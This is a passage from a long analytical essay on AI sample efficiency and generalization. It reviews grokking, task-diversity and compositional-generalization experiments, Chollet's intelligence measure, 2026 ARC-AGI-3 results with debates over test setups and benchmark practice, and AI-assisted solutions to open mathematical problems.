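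Gwern suggests trying the method first on arithmetic and small images, and testing the network on adversarial and difficult examples. If the network became efficient and robust at the same point in training, that would be good evidence that the two have a common cause. If it became efficient but stayed easy to fool, that would count against the proposal.

A broader test would not depend on one training method. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) predicts that, within one kind of task, more efficient systems lose less accuracy under distribution shift. It suggests that a correlation below 0.2 across at least 50 trained models would undermine this prediction. The paper does not define efficiency simply as the number of examples needed, but the same test would work for sample efficiency. Researchers would train many models on the same data, varying their efficiency in unrelated ways,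 such as by changing size, regularization and design. They would then compare models with equal in-distribution accuracy on several shifted test sets.

The models compared should have learned from the same data, because otherwise the more robust ones may simply have seen more varied text. The models from the fixed-data experiments already meet this condition. Their developers could test them on medical notes, legal documents or computer code to see whether the efficient ones predict such text better than data-hungry models that do equally well on web text. If the efficient models did consistently better across very different methods of saving data, that would be strong evidence for the shared-cause claim. An advantage for only one method would suggest that the method matters more than the amount of data it saves.

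## When varied data produce a general rule

The experiments with photographs and drawings did not show whether enough variety leads a network to learn a rule that works on new kinds of input. Small artificial tasks suit this question better, because researchers know the right rule and can control exactly how varied the training data are. In several such tasks, the network memorized answers or used a shortcut when it had little data, but learned the intended rule when it had more.

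### Why storing answers gets more expensive

On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 makes 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and each answer is one of 113 numbers, which takes about 6.8 bits to store. A lookup table therefore grows with every sum in the training set, while a rule for adding stays the same size. If the rule took 6,800 bits, it would be smaller than the table once the training set had more than about 1,000 sums.

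Networks can switch from memorizing examples to applying a general rule, sometimes long after they have fitted their training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the possible divisions on a 97-hour clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no direct information that 5 comes after 4. It got almost all of its training examples right within 1,000 updates to its weights. On the divisions it had not seen, it hardly improved on guessing until 100,000 updates, and it approached a perfect score only after about a million. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

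Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Theirs trained on 30% of the sums on the 113-hour clock. It placed each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers became adding angles. Given two numbers a and b, it scored each possible answer c by adding up waves of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

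for five values of k. Every wave reaches its peak of 1 at the right answer. A single wave would be a poor guide, since with k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, but at a wrong answer the five waves rarely come close to their peaks together. When the researchers removed these waves from the network's output, it did no better than guessing. When they removed everything else, it did slightly better than before. The network had clearly found a rule, and nobody had built that rule in.

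Nanda and colleagues also tracked the rule during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorized. Over the next 8,000 passes, the rule gradually formed, but accuracy on new sums hardly changed. The network then lost its stored answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. Someone who tested it after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it could only memorize, even though most of the rule had already formed.

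The switch from memorizing to using a general rule probably depends on weight decay, which favours solutions with small weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) compared how large the weights must be for each solution to give answers with a certain confidence. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize, and found that more examples required larger weights. In networks that had found the rule, the number of examples did not affect the weight size required. Above some critical number of examples, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorizing does. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay.

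A simple rule is of no use if training cannot find it. When Power and colleagues trained networks on 25% to 30% of the table for a more complicated operation, each percentage point of data they removed lengthened training by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes training five to eight times as long. For x³ + xy² + y on the 97-hour clock, their networks only memorized the examples in the training time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

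### Variety and abstract roles

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the training data in four ways and looked inside the networks to see what they had learned. Each problem gave one complete example of a pattern and then a second example to finish. After "dog cup dog, sun key" the right continuation is "sun" (the pattern is ABA), and after "dog cup cup, sun key" it is "key" (ABB). The actual problems used arbitrary symbols instead of words. Most of the networks used the smallest GPT-2 design, with about 90 million weights.

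Li and Webb tested whether a network used the abstract roles A and B by altering its internal activity. They averaged the activity at the example's third symbol over many ABA problems, and did the same for ABB problems. Then, in a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average, without changing any symbols. If the network represents the role separately from the symbol and relies on that role, its answer should flip from "sun" to "key". The flip rate is the share of problems in which the answer flipped.

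| What the researchers varied | Least variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of symbols tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Number of symbols, with 2 rules | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 symbols | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The first row is the least surprising, since networks with very few examples also failed on new problems. The second is more informative. When every symbol appeared only as A or only as B, a network could solve all the training problems by learning each symbol's role. Accuracy on new problems from the same source stayed near its maximum at every level of this bias, so an ordinary test could not have detected the difference. When the researchers swapped the symbols' roles, networks trained on fully biased data with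 100 symbols failed.

Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed the test, even though the misleading cue had been right in every training example. In the supermarket case, by contrast, no number of photographs helps if the tray always matches. The difference is that a rule about tray colour stays equally simple however many photographs there are, whereas this shortcut is a list with one entry per symbol. The list is a hundred times longer for 10,000 symbols than for 100, while comparing the third symbol with the first two is just as simple. More varied data can therefore lead a network to the general rule even when a misleading cue is always right in training, provided the network has to learn that cue case by case.

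Flip rates also depend on when the researchers measure them. The bias experiment also seems to have used 100 symbols and two rules, yet its unbiased networks reached 98%, compared with 5% in the last row. The difference is probably due to timing. With small vocabularies, networks first solved the problems using simple statistics of the symbols, and the flip rate rose only much later, as in grokking. A smaller network, with half a million weights, skipped the statistical stage. With 50 symbols, its flip rate was already 96% when it first solved the task, compared with 0% for the standard network. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network was too small to learn the statistical solution.

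They then removed features of the standard design that seemed useful for abstract reasoning, and finally attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to the others. A plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, and bias lowered its flip rate just as it did for the standard design. It needed about 40,000 updates to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the standard design. At 24 new problems per update, that is roughly a million problems instead of half a million. The plain network needed twice the data but ended up with much the same ability, as the cost view predicts. However, every problem had its symbols in the same five positions. A plain network has separate weights for each position, so it would probably have done badly if the pattern had appeared somewhere new.

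Variety also mattered in a second task, in which a network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". Restricting each symbol to one role cut the flip rate from 100% to 44%. The flip rate was 23% with only five symbols and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

Amodei's main example of generalization was GPT-2 continuing a list of house sizes and prices. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied a controlled version of that skill. Each task was defined by eight coefficients. An input was a list of eight numbers, and the output was the sum of each number times its coefficient, plus noise. A network got up to 16 examples of a task in its prompt and had to predict the output for the next input. All its training prompts came from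 a fixed pool of tasks, and the researchers varied the size of that pool.

A network could do this by remembering the pool. It would compare each stored task with the examples in the prompt and average the stored coefficients, giving each task a weight proportional to

exp(−S / 2σ²)

where S is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ², the variance of the noise, is 0.25. A stored task with S = 1 then counts about 55 times as much as one with S = 3. No method does better on tasks from the pool, but this one does badly on others. The alternative is ridge regression, a general method that looks for the coefficients that best fit the examples, with a penalty for large coefficients. It needs no stored tasks.

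With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the networks behaved as if they remembered the pool. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. When the pool held between about 1,000 and 16,000 tasks, more prompts from the same tasks pushed a network away from ridge regression. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more prompts brought it closer, even though remembering the pool would still have given a lower training error. Extra data from the same tasks could therefore harm or improve performance on new tasks, depending on how varied the pool was.

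Coverage doesn't easily explain this. The number of tasks needed to cover all possible coefficients grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, but when Raventós and colleagues went from 8 coefficients to 32, the threshold rose only about fourfold, to roughly 65,000 tasks. The networks had learned a method that also worked on tasks between and beyond those in the pool. The new tasks were still weighted sums with coefficients from the same distribution, though, so the experiment supports broad repair within one family of tasks but doesn't show whether it extends to another.

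### Recombining known parts

Many situations are new only because they combine familiar parts in a new way. Handling them is called compositional generalization, and the amount of data it requires can grow quickly. Suppose the supermarket chain has 50 kinds of fruit from 50 countries. The fruit and the country together determine the supplier (one of 50), and the supplier and the day (one of 50) determine the price. Two tables of 2,500 entries each, 5,000 facts in all, are enough to work out all 125,000 prices. But the network receives only the fruit, country, day and price, with no indication that suppliers exist.

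It can still discover that two pairs of fruit and country are interchangeable. If Spanish lemons and Kenyan mangoes cost the same on several days, they may share a supplier, and the network can use Tuesday's price for the lemons to predict Tuesday's price for the mangoes. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, call this pattern matching, and proved how much data it takes. If each list has n items and a learner wants k shared days as evidence before it treats two pairs as interchangeable, then for large n it needs about n^c examples, with

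c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

Requiring two shared days gives an exponent of c = 2.25. In experiments with random tables of this kind, the exponent was 2.26, so doubling the length of every list multiplied the data needed by about 4.8. The same doubling only quadruples the number of underlying facts but increases the number of combinations eightfold. The exponent was about the same for networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion weights.

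With 50 items per list, about 61,000 combinations consisted entirely of facts that could occur in training. The networks needed about 20,000 of them to get the rest right, although 5,000 would have been enough for a learner that required only one shared day. The networks never did better than guessing on combinations that included a fact missing from training. Because the tables were random, a person could not have guessed the missing entry either, so this failure is not a sign of weakness.

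The task becomes much harder if the country also affects the price directly, through a tax. Spanish lemons and Kenyan mangoes may then have the same supplier but different prices, so the network finds interchangeable pairs only within a single country. On a task like this, networks failed to generalize fully in normal training even with 50,000 of the 61,000 combinations. One reached 96% after extremely long training, but it still had no unified internal representation of the equivalent of a supplier.

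Including written-out intermediate steps in the training data helped. It lowered the exponent for a three-step task from 2.58 to 1.76, but did not fully eliminate the tax problem.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They found that standard networks learn to handle new combinations simply with more data and larger models, as long as the training data cover enough of the space of tasks. The two results are compatible, because in both cases generalization requires coverage. Chang and colleagues also removed every regularity except interchangeable parts, which makes their task harder than most real ones. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, a learner can use the fact that a + b equals b + a. Power and colleagues found that their networks tended to need less data for operations with this symmetry.

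A network that represents the parts separately may need to see very few combinations. For example, if it represents a red car as "red" plus "car", 19 well-chosen combinations of ten colours and ten objects determine all 100. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that image networks develop such additive representations when training includes more of the possible combinations, and that more data alone does not produce them. The large pretrained networks they tested, including CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

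A test can overestimate how well a model recombines what it knows, even if no test item appears in the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Different sequences can have the same overall effect, so a test sequence that is absent from the training data may still have an equivalent there. When no test sequence had such an equivalent, networks trained only on final answers scored close to zero. Networks that also trained on intermediate steps did worse when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions or next to unfamiliar neighbours. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, to predict the output of programs. Its performance improved significantly when the fine-tuning data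 included sequences equivalent to those in the test.

### Easy problems as a route to hard ones

Variety in difficulty matters too, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model may get feedback only on its final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, January 2026) proves this for a simple puzzle. The model receives a starting point and the links of two chains in jumbled order, and must name the end of the chain containing that point. It can write down intermediate steps. Following the links one at a time is the efficient method, but moving back and forth along the right chain also earns the reward eventually.

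If enough training problems start near the end of a chain, the model learns the efficient method, which works from any starting point, even one far from the end. If these easy problems become vanishingly rare, the model's behaviour barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an untrained model takes each step correctly 60% of the time and guesses between the two ends after any mistake. On a two-step problem, it gets both steps right 36% of the time, so correct steps noticeably affect the reward. On a 20-step problem, it gets every step right only about once in 27,000 attempts, so the reward depends almost entirely on luck.

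The proof concerns a very simplified one-layer model, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found supporting evidence in mathematical reasoning with language models based on Qwen, a family of open models. Their result is hard to fit into either view as usually stated. The model extends what it learned on short problems to long ones, which it could not do if it had learned only the individual cases in its training data. But no realistic number of long problems could have taught it the method.

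### From small tasks to large models

Large models seem to learn some rules of this kind. Webb and other colleagues had already used one task to find mechanisms for abstract roles in pretrained language models, and Li and Webb based their own task on it. Li and Webb's networks reproduced only part of those mechanisms, inferring the pattern in a similar way but completing it by a different method.

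The sudden switches from memorizing to a general rule, known as grokking, are less likely to carry over to language models. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on artificial tasks where it normally occurs, so the delay before a model generalizes depends on how researchers set up the training. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression. Varma and colleagues point out that clock arithmetic has one efficient rule and one inefficient way of memorizing, with nothing in between. Language requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, which a model probably learns at different speeds. The model may have a general rule for one skill while still relying on stored answers for another.

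Nobody knows how to count tasks in ordinary text, so developers cannot use the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found to decide how much variety is enough. It is also unclear whether larger models need less variety. Li and Webb's larger network relied on the statistical solution for longer, and Raventós and colleagues' threshold rose when they made small networks bigger. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, model size hardly affected how fast data needs grew. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger models helped, but they had also increased the data.

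A network can also lose a general rule it has learned. Varma and colleagues took networks that had mastered clock addition and continued training them on a small part of the table. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the remaining sums dropped from 100% to almost zero, even though every example was correct and the networks had seen it before. Memorizing had become the more efficient solution. Something similar may have happened when Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small, uniform set of facts and the models picked up a shortcut despite their varied pretraining. Developers may therefore have to keep including varied data in later training to preserve what the model learned from it, whereas the cost view treats data as a one-time expense.

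## How to measure how fast a trained model learns something new

A deployed model sometimes faces a task unlike anything in its training data and has to learn it from instructions or by trial and error. If the deficit view is right, the model will need far more experience than a person would. Testing this requires measuring marginal sample efficiency, and the best-known attempt began with a definition of intelligence.

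### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its developers may have produced that skill by building in knowledge, as IBM did with its chess computer Deep Blue, or by adding training data. In the extreme case, a program stores situations with the right responses and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited recordings of play, such a program could master any video game, but it would learn nothing useful for other tasks.

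Skill is better evidence of general learning ability in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things. A machine may play well without such abilities. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

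Like Sutskever's comparison of two students, this argument shows that vast data can hide how well a system generalizes, not that needing the data makes it generalize badly. Chollet separately claimed that the deep networks of 2019 did work much like a store of answers. He allowed that later networks might generalize better, but said that high scores alone could not prove it. Researchers would also have to account for what a system knew beforehand and how much it had practised.

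### Intelligence as learning efficiency

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For a single task, his measure is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The last three quantities are fractions of the shortest program that can do the task well enough. Priors are the part the learner has at the start. Experience is the part that training supplies, counting repeats of anything the learner failed to absorb before. Generalization difficulty is the part that neither priors nor training supplies.

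Suppose the shortest program for recognizing fruit at the street market is 1,000 bits long. Network A starts with 200 of those bits and gets 300 from photographs of the shops, so it must get the other 500 by generalizing. If it reaches full skill at the market, it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. Network B reaches the same skill but needs the same 300 bits three times, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.45. If the supermarket chain instead photographs the market so thoroughly that training supplies everything, the generalization difficulty is zero, and so is the score, however well the network performs.

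By this definition, efficiency and generalization are nearly the same thing. Anyone who accepts it must call a data-hungry learner less intelligent than an efficient one that achieves the same result, but that doesn't mean the data-hungry learner will fail in new situations. Networks A and B are equally good at the market, and B scores lower only because it needed more data to get there. To tell whether slow learners usually do worse in new places, we need evidence such as comparisons between learners with equal in-distribution accuracy.

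The score also depends on what counts as the learner, a choice similar to the one between total and marginal sample efficiency. Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the program it produces. For most networks, the system is the training procedure and the program is the trained network, but a language model can also learn after training. If the trained model is the learner, its pretraining data count as priors only to the extent that they are relevant to the new task. The cost view relies on learning from one task carrying over to the next. Chollet assumed no such carry-over, to keep the mathematics simple, though he noted that the definition could be extended.

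Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the length of the shortest program. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, pointed out that a program's length also depends on the programming language. If the generalization difficulty is 1/100 in one language, and another language adds a million bits to both program lengths in that ratio, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich also doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning.

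Chollet did not present his definition as the only correct one. The rules for fair tests that he drew from it are more useful than the formula. The learners should attempt the same tasks, reach the same level of skill, start with similar priors and have no chance to practise beforehand. The tester then measures how much experience each learner needs.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's first test based on these principles, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. For a language model, this is in-context learning.

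The best score by a model on the test rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown (quoted in Willison, 2024). However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles.

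The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for those in ARC-AGI-1. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Results*, the official score page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

These scores may partly reflect practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The puzzles represent each colour with a number. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The foundation concluded that the model's training data must have included many such puzzles.

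The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, which removes many of the familiar cues that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. They still assumed that players understand objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals.

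Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics. A game qualified only if random play beat each level no more than once in 10,000 attempts and at least two members of the public completed every level on their first attempt. Usually about ten people tried each game.

The foundation's summary that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and 145 of them (42%) ended with every level complete.

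### Counting actions

The score measures how many actions a model needs compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without squaring, the first model would score 50%, which the designers considered too generous. In practice, the foundation stops a model after five times the human median, so a model that completes a level scores at least about 4%.

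Later levels count more because they require the player to combine lessons from earlier levels. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that completes only the first four therefore can't score more than 10/15, or 67%, for that game.

At first the baseline on each level was the second-best human player, so one lucky player could set a standard that others had little chance of meeting. The score for each level was capped at 100%. The foundation later changed the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level, and raised the cap to 115%.

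The second change lets strong levels make up for a weak one. Suppose a player clearly beats the baseline on every level of a five-level game except the fourth, where it needs 25% more actions than the baseline. That level scores (1/1.25)² = 64%. Under the old cap, the player would score 90% for the game. Under the new one, extra credit from the other levels raises the score to the maximum of 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they do not explain what happened later in 2026.

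### What happened in 2026

When the test came out in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, though as an agent it had solved nearly every problem in the esoteric programming languages. On this test, it had no documentation or tools and had to discover both the rules and the goal.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% and describes three common failures that the foundation found in 160 recordings of play.

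The models' most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on moves that make sense only in those games. They could also complete a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character, a mistake that did no harm on that level but ruined its attempt at the second.

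The model mistook a new game for Breakout because it relied on a resemblance to its training data, even though the rules were different. This is close to what the deficit view predicts. People make this kind of mistake too, but many of those who played these games corrected it.

Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the 55 semi-private games, which the public cannot see but companies' models receive during testing. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes older parts of a long session.

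| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No score |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | No score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two standard scores for November come from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The foundation's results page lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, which was evidently not the standard one.

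ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions the model and people take. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. It took notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected efficiency in actions to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games.

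The foundation called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence. It defines that as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its main reservation is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real situations are more complex and open-ended.

The deficit view predicts that a trained model needs far more experience than a person, which is false for these games. In June 2026, Patel doubted that developers had done much to reduce the total data that models need. If they still hadn't by September, models went from far behind people to ahead of them at learning new games while they needed about as much data in total as before. A system can therefore use data very inefficiently overall and still learn some new things quickly.

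### Whether the setup did the work

GPT-6 Astra's score differed by 37 points between the two setups, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the result is due to the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different setups. On the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large rise for two months.

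OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the test setup can affect a model's score. The standard setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the session exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 by 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could look back at no more than about 42 grids. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized older messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

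These settings let the model keep a memory but give it no advice about the games. People also remember what they were thinking on the previous move, so the adapted setup seems the fairer comparison. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software made for the benchmark. The foundation has seen that such software can be narrow. One program from outside researchers raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

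The standard setup is still useful for testing whether a model can identify what is worth writing down without being told. The foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to do this. In November, the leading models still fell short of that standard.

### Whether the models had practised

A more serious objection is that developers may have trained their models on many similar games. The foundation foresaw this and tries to discount systems prepared specifically for its test, but it can't inspect what companies train on. Chollet's rule that nobody should be able to practise for the test is also hard to keep once the format is public.

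Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 raised this suspicion in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the record 30.2% score to strong logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public. The article also reports results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games. There, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did about as well as Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

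Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single poor result could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Some of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from practice on similar games.

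The later results would still be informative after practice, because the private games have their own mechanics and a model cannot beat them by repeating solutions to the public ones. If training on thousands of games produced a model that can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person, the model learned a general method within that family of tasks. Raventós and colleagues' networks did something similar when trained on enough regression tasks. This would be a broad fix of the kind Amodei expects from varied data, but perhaps only for games on a grid. Witness scores for the September and November models would help show how far the ability extends.

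### Thinking instead of acting

The foundation doesn't count reasoning steps as actions, so a model can consider hundreds of possible moves before making one without lowering its score. This is the right choice for measuring sample efficiency, because the model gets new data from the game only when it acts.

The models were efficient with experience but not with money. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Testers had little reason to save actions, because their bonus depended on completing games. Some of the gap in actions may reflect people pressing keys to see what happened, which is often quicker than thinking.

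Thinking can replace experience here because the rules are fixed and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Once a player knows the rules, it can work out the rest without playing further. That would be much harder for someone learning how a particular group of customers behaves, because they couldn't work out most of the facts by thinking alone.

### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

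In-context learning doesn't change the weights, so Astra loses what it learned about a game when the session ends, unless someone saves its notes. A person who has played for 20 minutes will usually remember something about the game the next day.

Patel's argument about hundreds of experts concerns the other kind of learning, in which developers add a lasting skill by changing the weights. The ARC-AGI-3 paper makes the related argument that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and their answers can be checked exactly, and that providing both is expensive. The games cannot test this, because their designers removed almost everything that requires knowledge, and learning a small set of rules quickly is different from learning a profession.

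The two kinds of learning matter to different parts of the dispute. When a model in use encounters something unfamiliar, there is normally no time to retrain it, so its success depends largely on what it can learn from its prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore direct evidence about failure in new situations, at least simple ones. The need for hundreds of experts is mainly evidence about expense, which fits the cost view.

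The distinction does not hold for work that takes months to learn. OpenAI's July experiment gave the model room for 175,000 tokens. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour and 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 67 hours of language, or less than two working weeks. Summaries and saved notes extend that limit, and Knoche expects external memory to be enough for much of white-collar work. But summaries leave things out, and an experienced employee may rely on details nobody would think to write down. If notes are a poor substitute for learning in the weights, slow learning there will limit what a model can do as well as add to its cost.

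A network can sometimes learn from very few examples by updating its weights. The best entries in the foundation's 2024 competition used test-time training, which briefly trains a network on material from the puzzle it is about to solve, and reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Such an update only has to work for one puzzle, while a lasting update has to add the new skill without damaging old ones. In experiments by Varma and colleagues, networks that had learned a general rule lost it after further training on too few examples.

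A fairer comparison with people would test both kinds of learning on the same material. A model and a group of people could each play the first half of an unfamiliar game. Developers would then train the model's weights on a record of its own play and clear its prompt, while the people went home for a week. Testers would count the actions each took in the second half. If the model did well after training only on that record, Patel's hundreds of experts would be better evidence of how companies buy data than of how models learn. If it needed thousands of extra examples to retain what it had worked out in 50 moves, people would be better at lasting learning, even if the model learned a new game faster.

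## How to judge success on problems nobody had solved

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew how to win every game, and a company could train a model on thousands of similar games. But a model that solves an open research problem can't have memorized the solution, because nobody knew it when the model's training ended. That makes the contamination tests described earlier unnecessary, though the model may still have memorized every method used in the solution.

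### What a new answer rules out

A correct answer to an open problem has several possible explanations, and its being new excludes only one of them.

| Explanation | Does a new answer exclude it? | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: the answer was in the training data | Yes | Experts find no earlier solution |
| Recombination: the model joined known methods | No | Experts find a step with no precedent |
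| Search: the model tried a great many ideas and a checker picked out the right one | No | The model needed few attempts |
| Selection: the developer published only the successes | No | People named the problem in advance, or the developer reports every attempt |

Even retrieval takes some care to rule out, because a problem can stay on lists of open problems after somebody has solved it in an obscure paper. Recombination of known methods is the hardest explanation to exclude, but most human research also combines known methods. Recombination supports the view that models generalize poorly only if they fail whenever the known methods are not close enough to the problem.

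Search depends on a program that can check whether a proposed solution is right. Mathematicians can use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model picks the right next step 90% of the time. It gets all 100 right about once in 38,000 attempts, which is feasible. If it picks the right step only half the time, it needs about 10^30 attempts, far too many to run. Lean can reject invalid steps early, but many valid steps don't lead to a proof. Search can therefore make a model much more successful only if the model already guesses well.

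Selective reporting makes a model look more reliable than it is, because readers don't learn how often the model failed, though the selection doesn't make a false proof true.

### Three results from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. The positions of these points determine how regularly prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

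The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. A checker confirms only the formal statement it receives, so volunteers used two independent tools to make sure that the statement matched experts' existing formalization of the Riemann hypothesis. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof.

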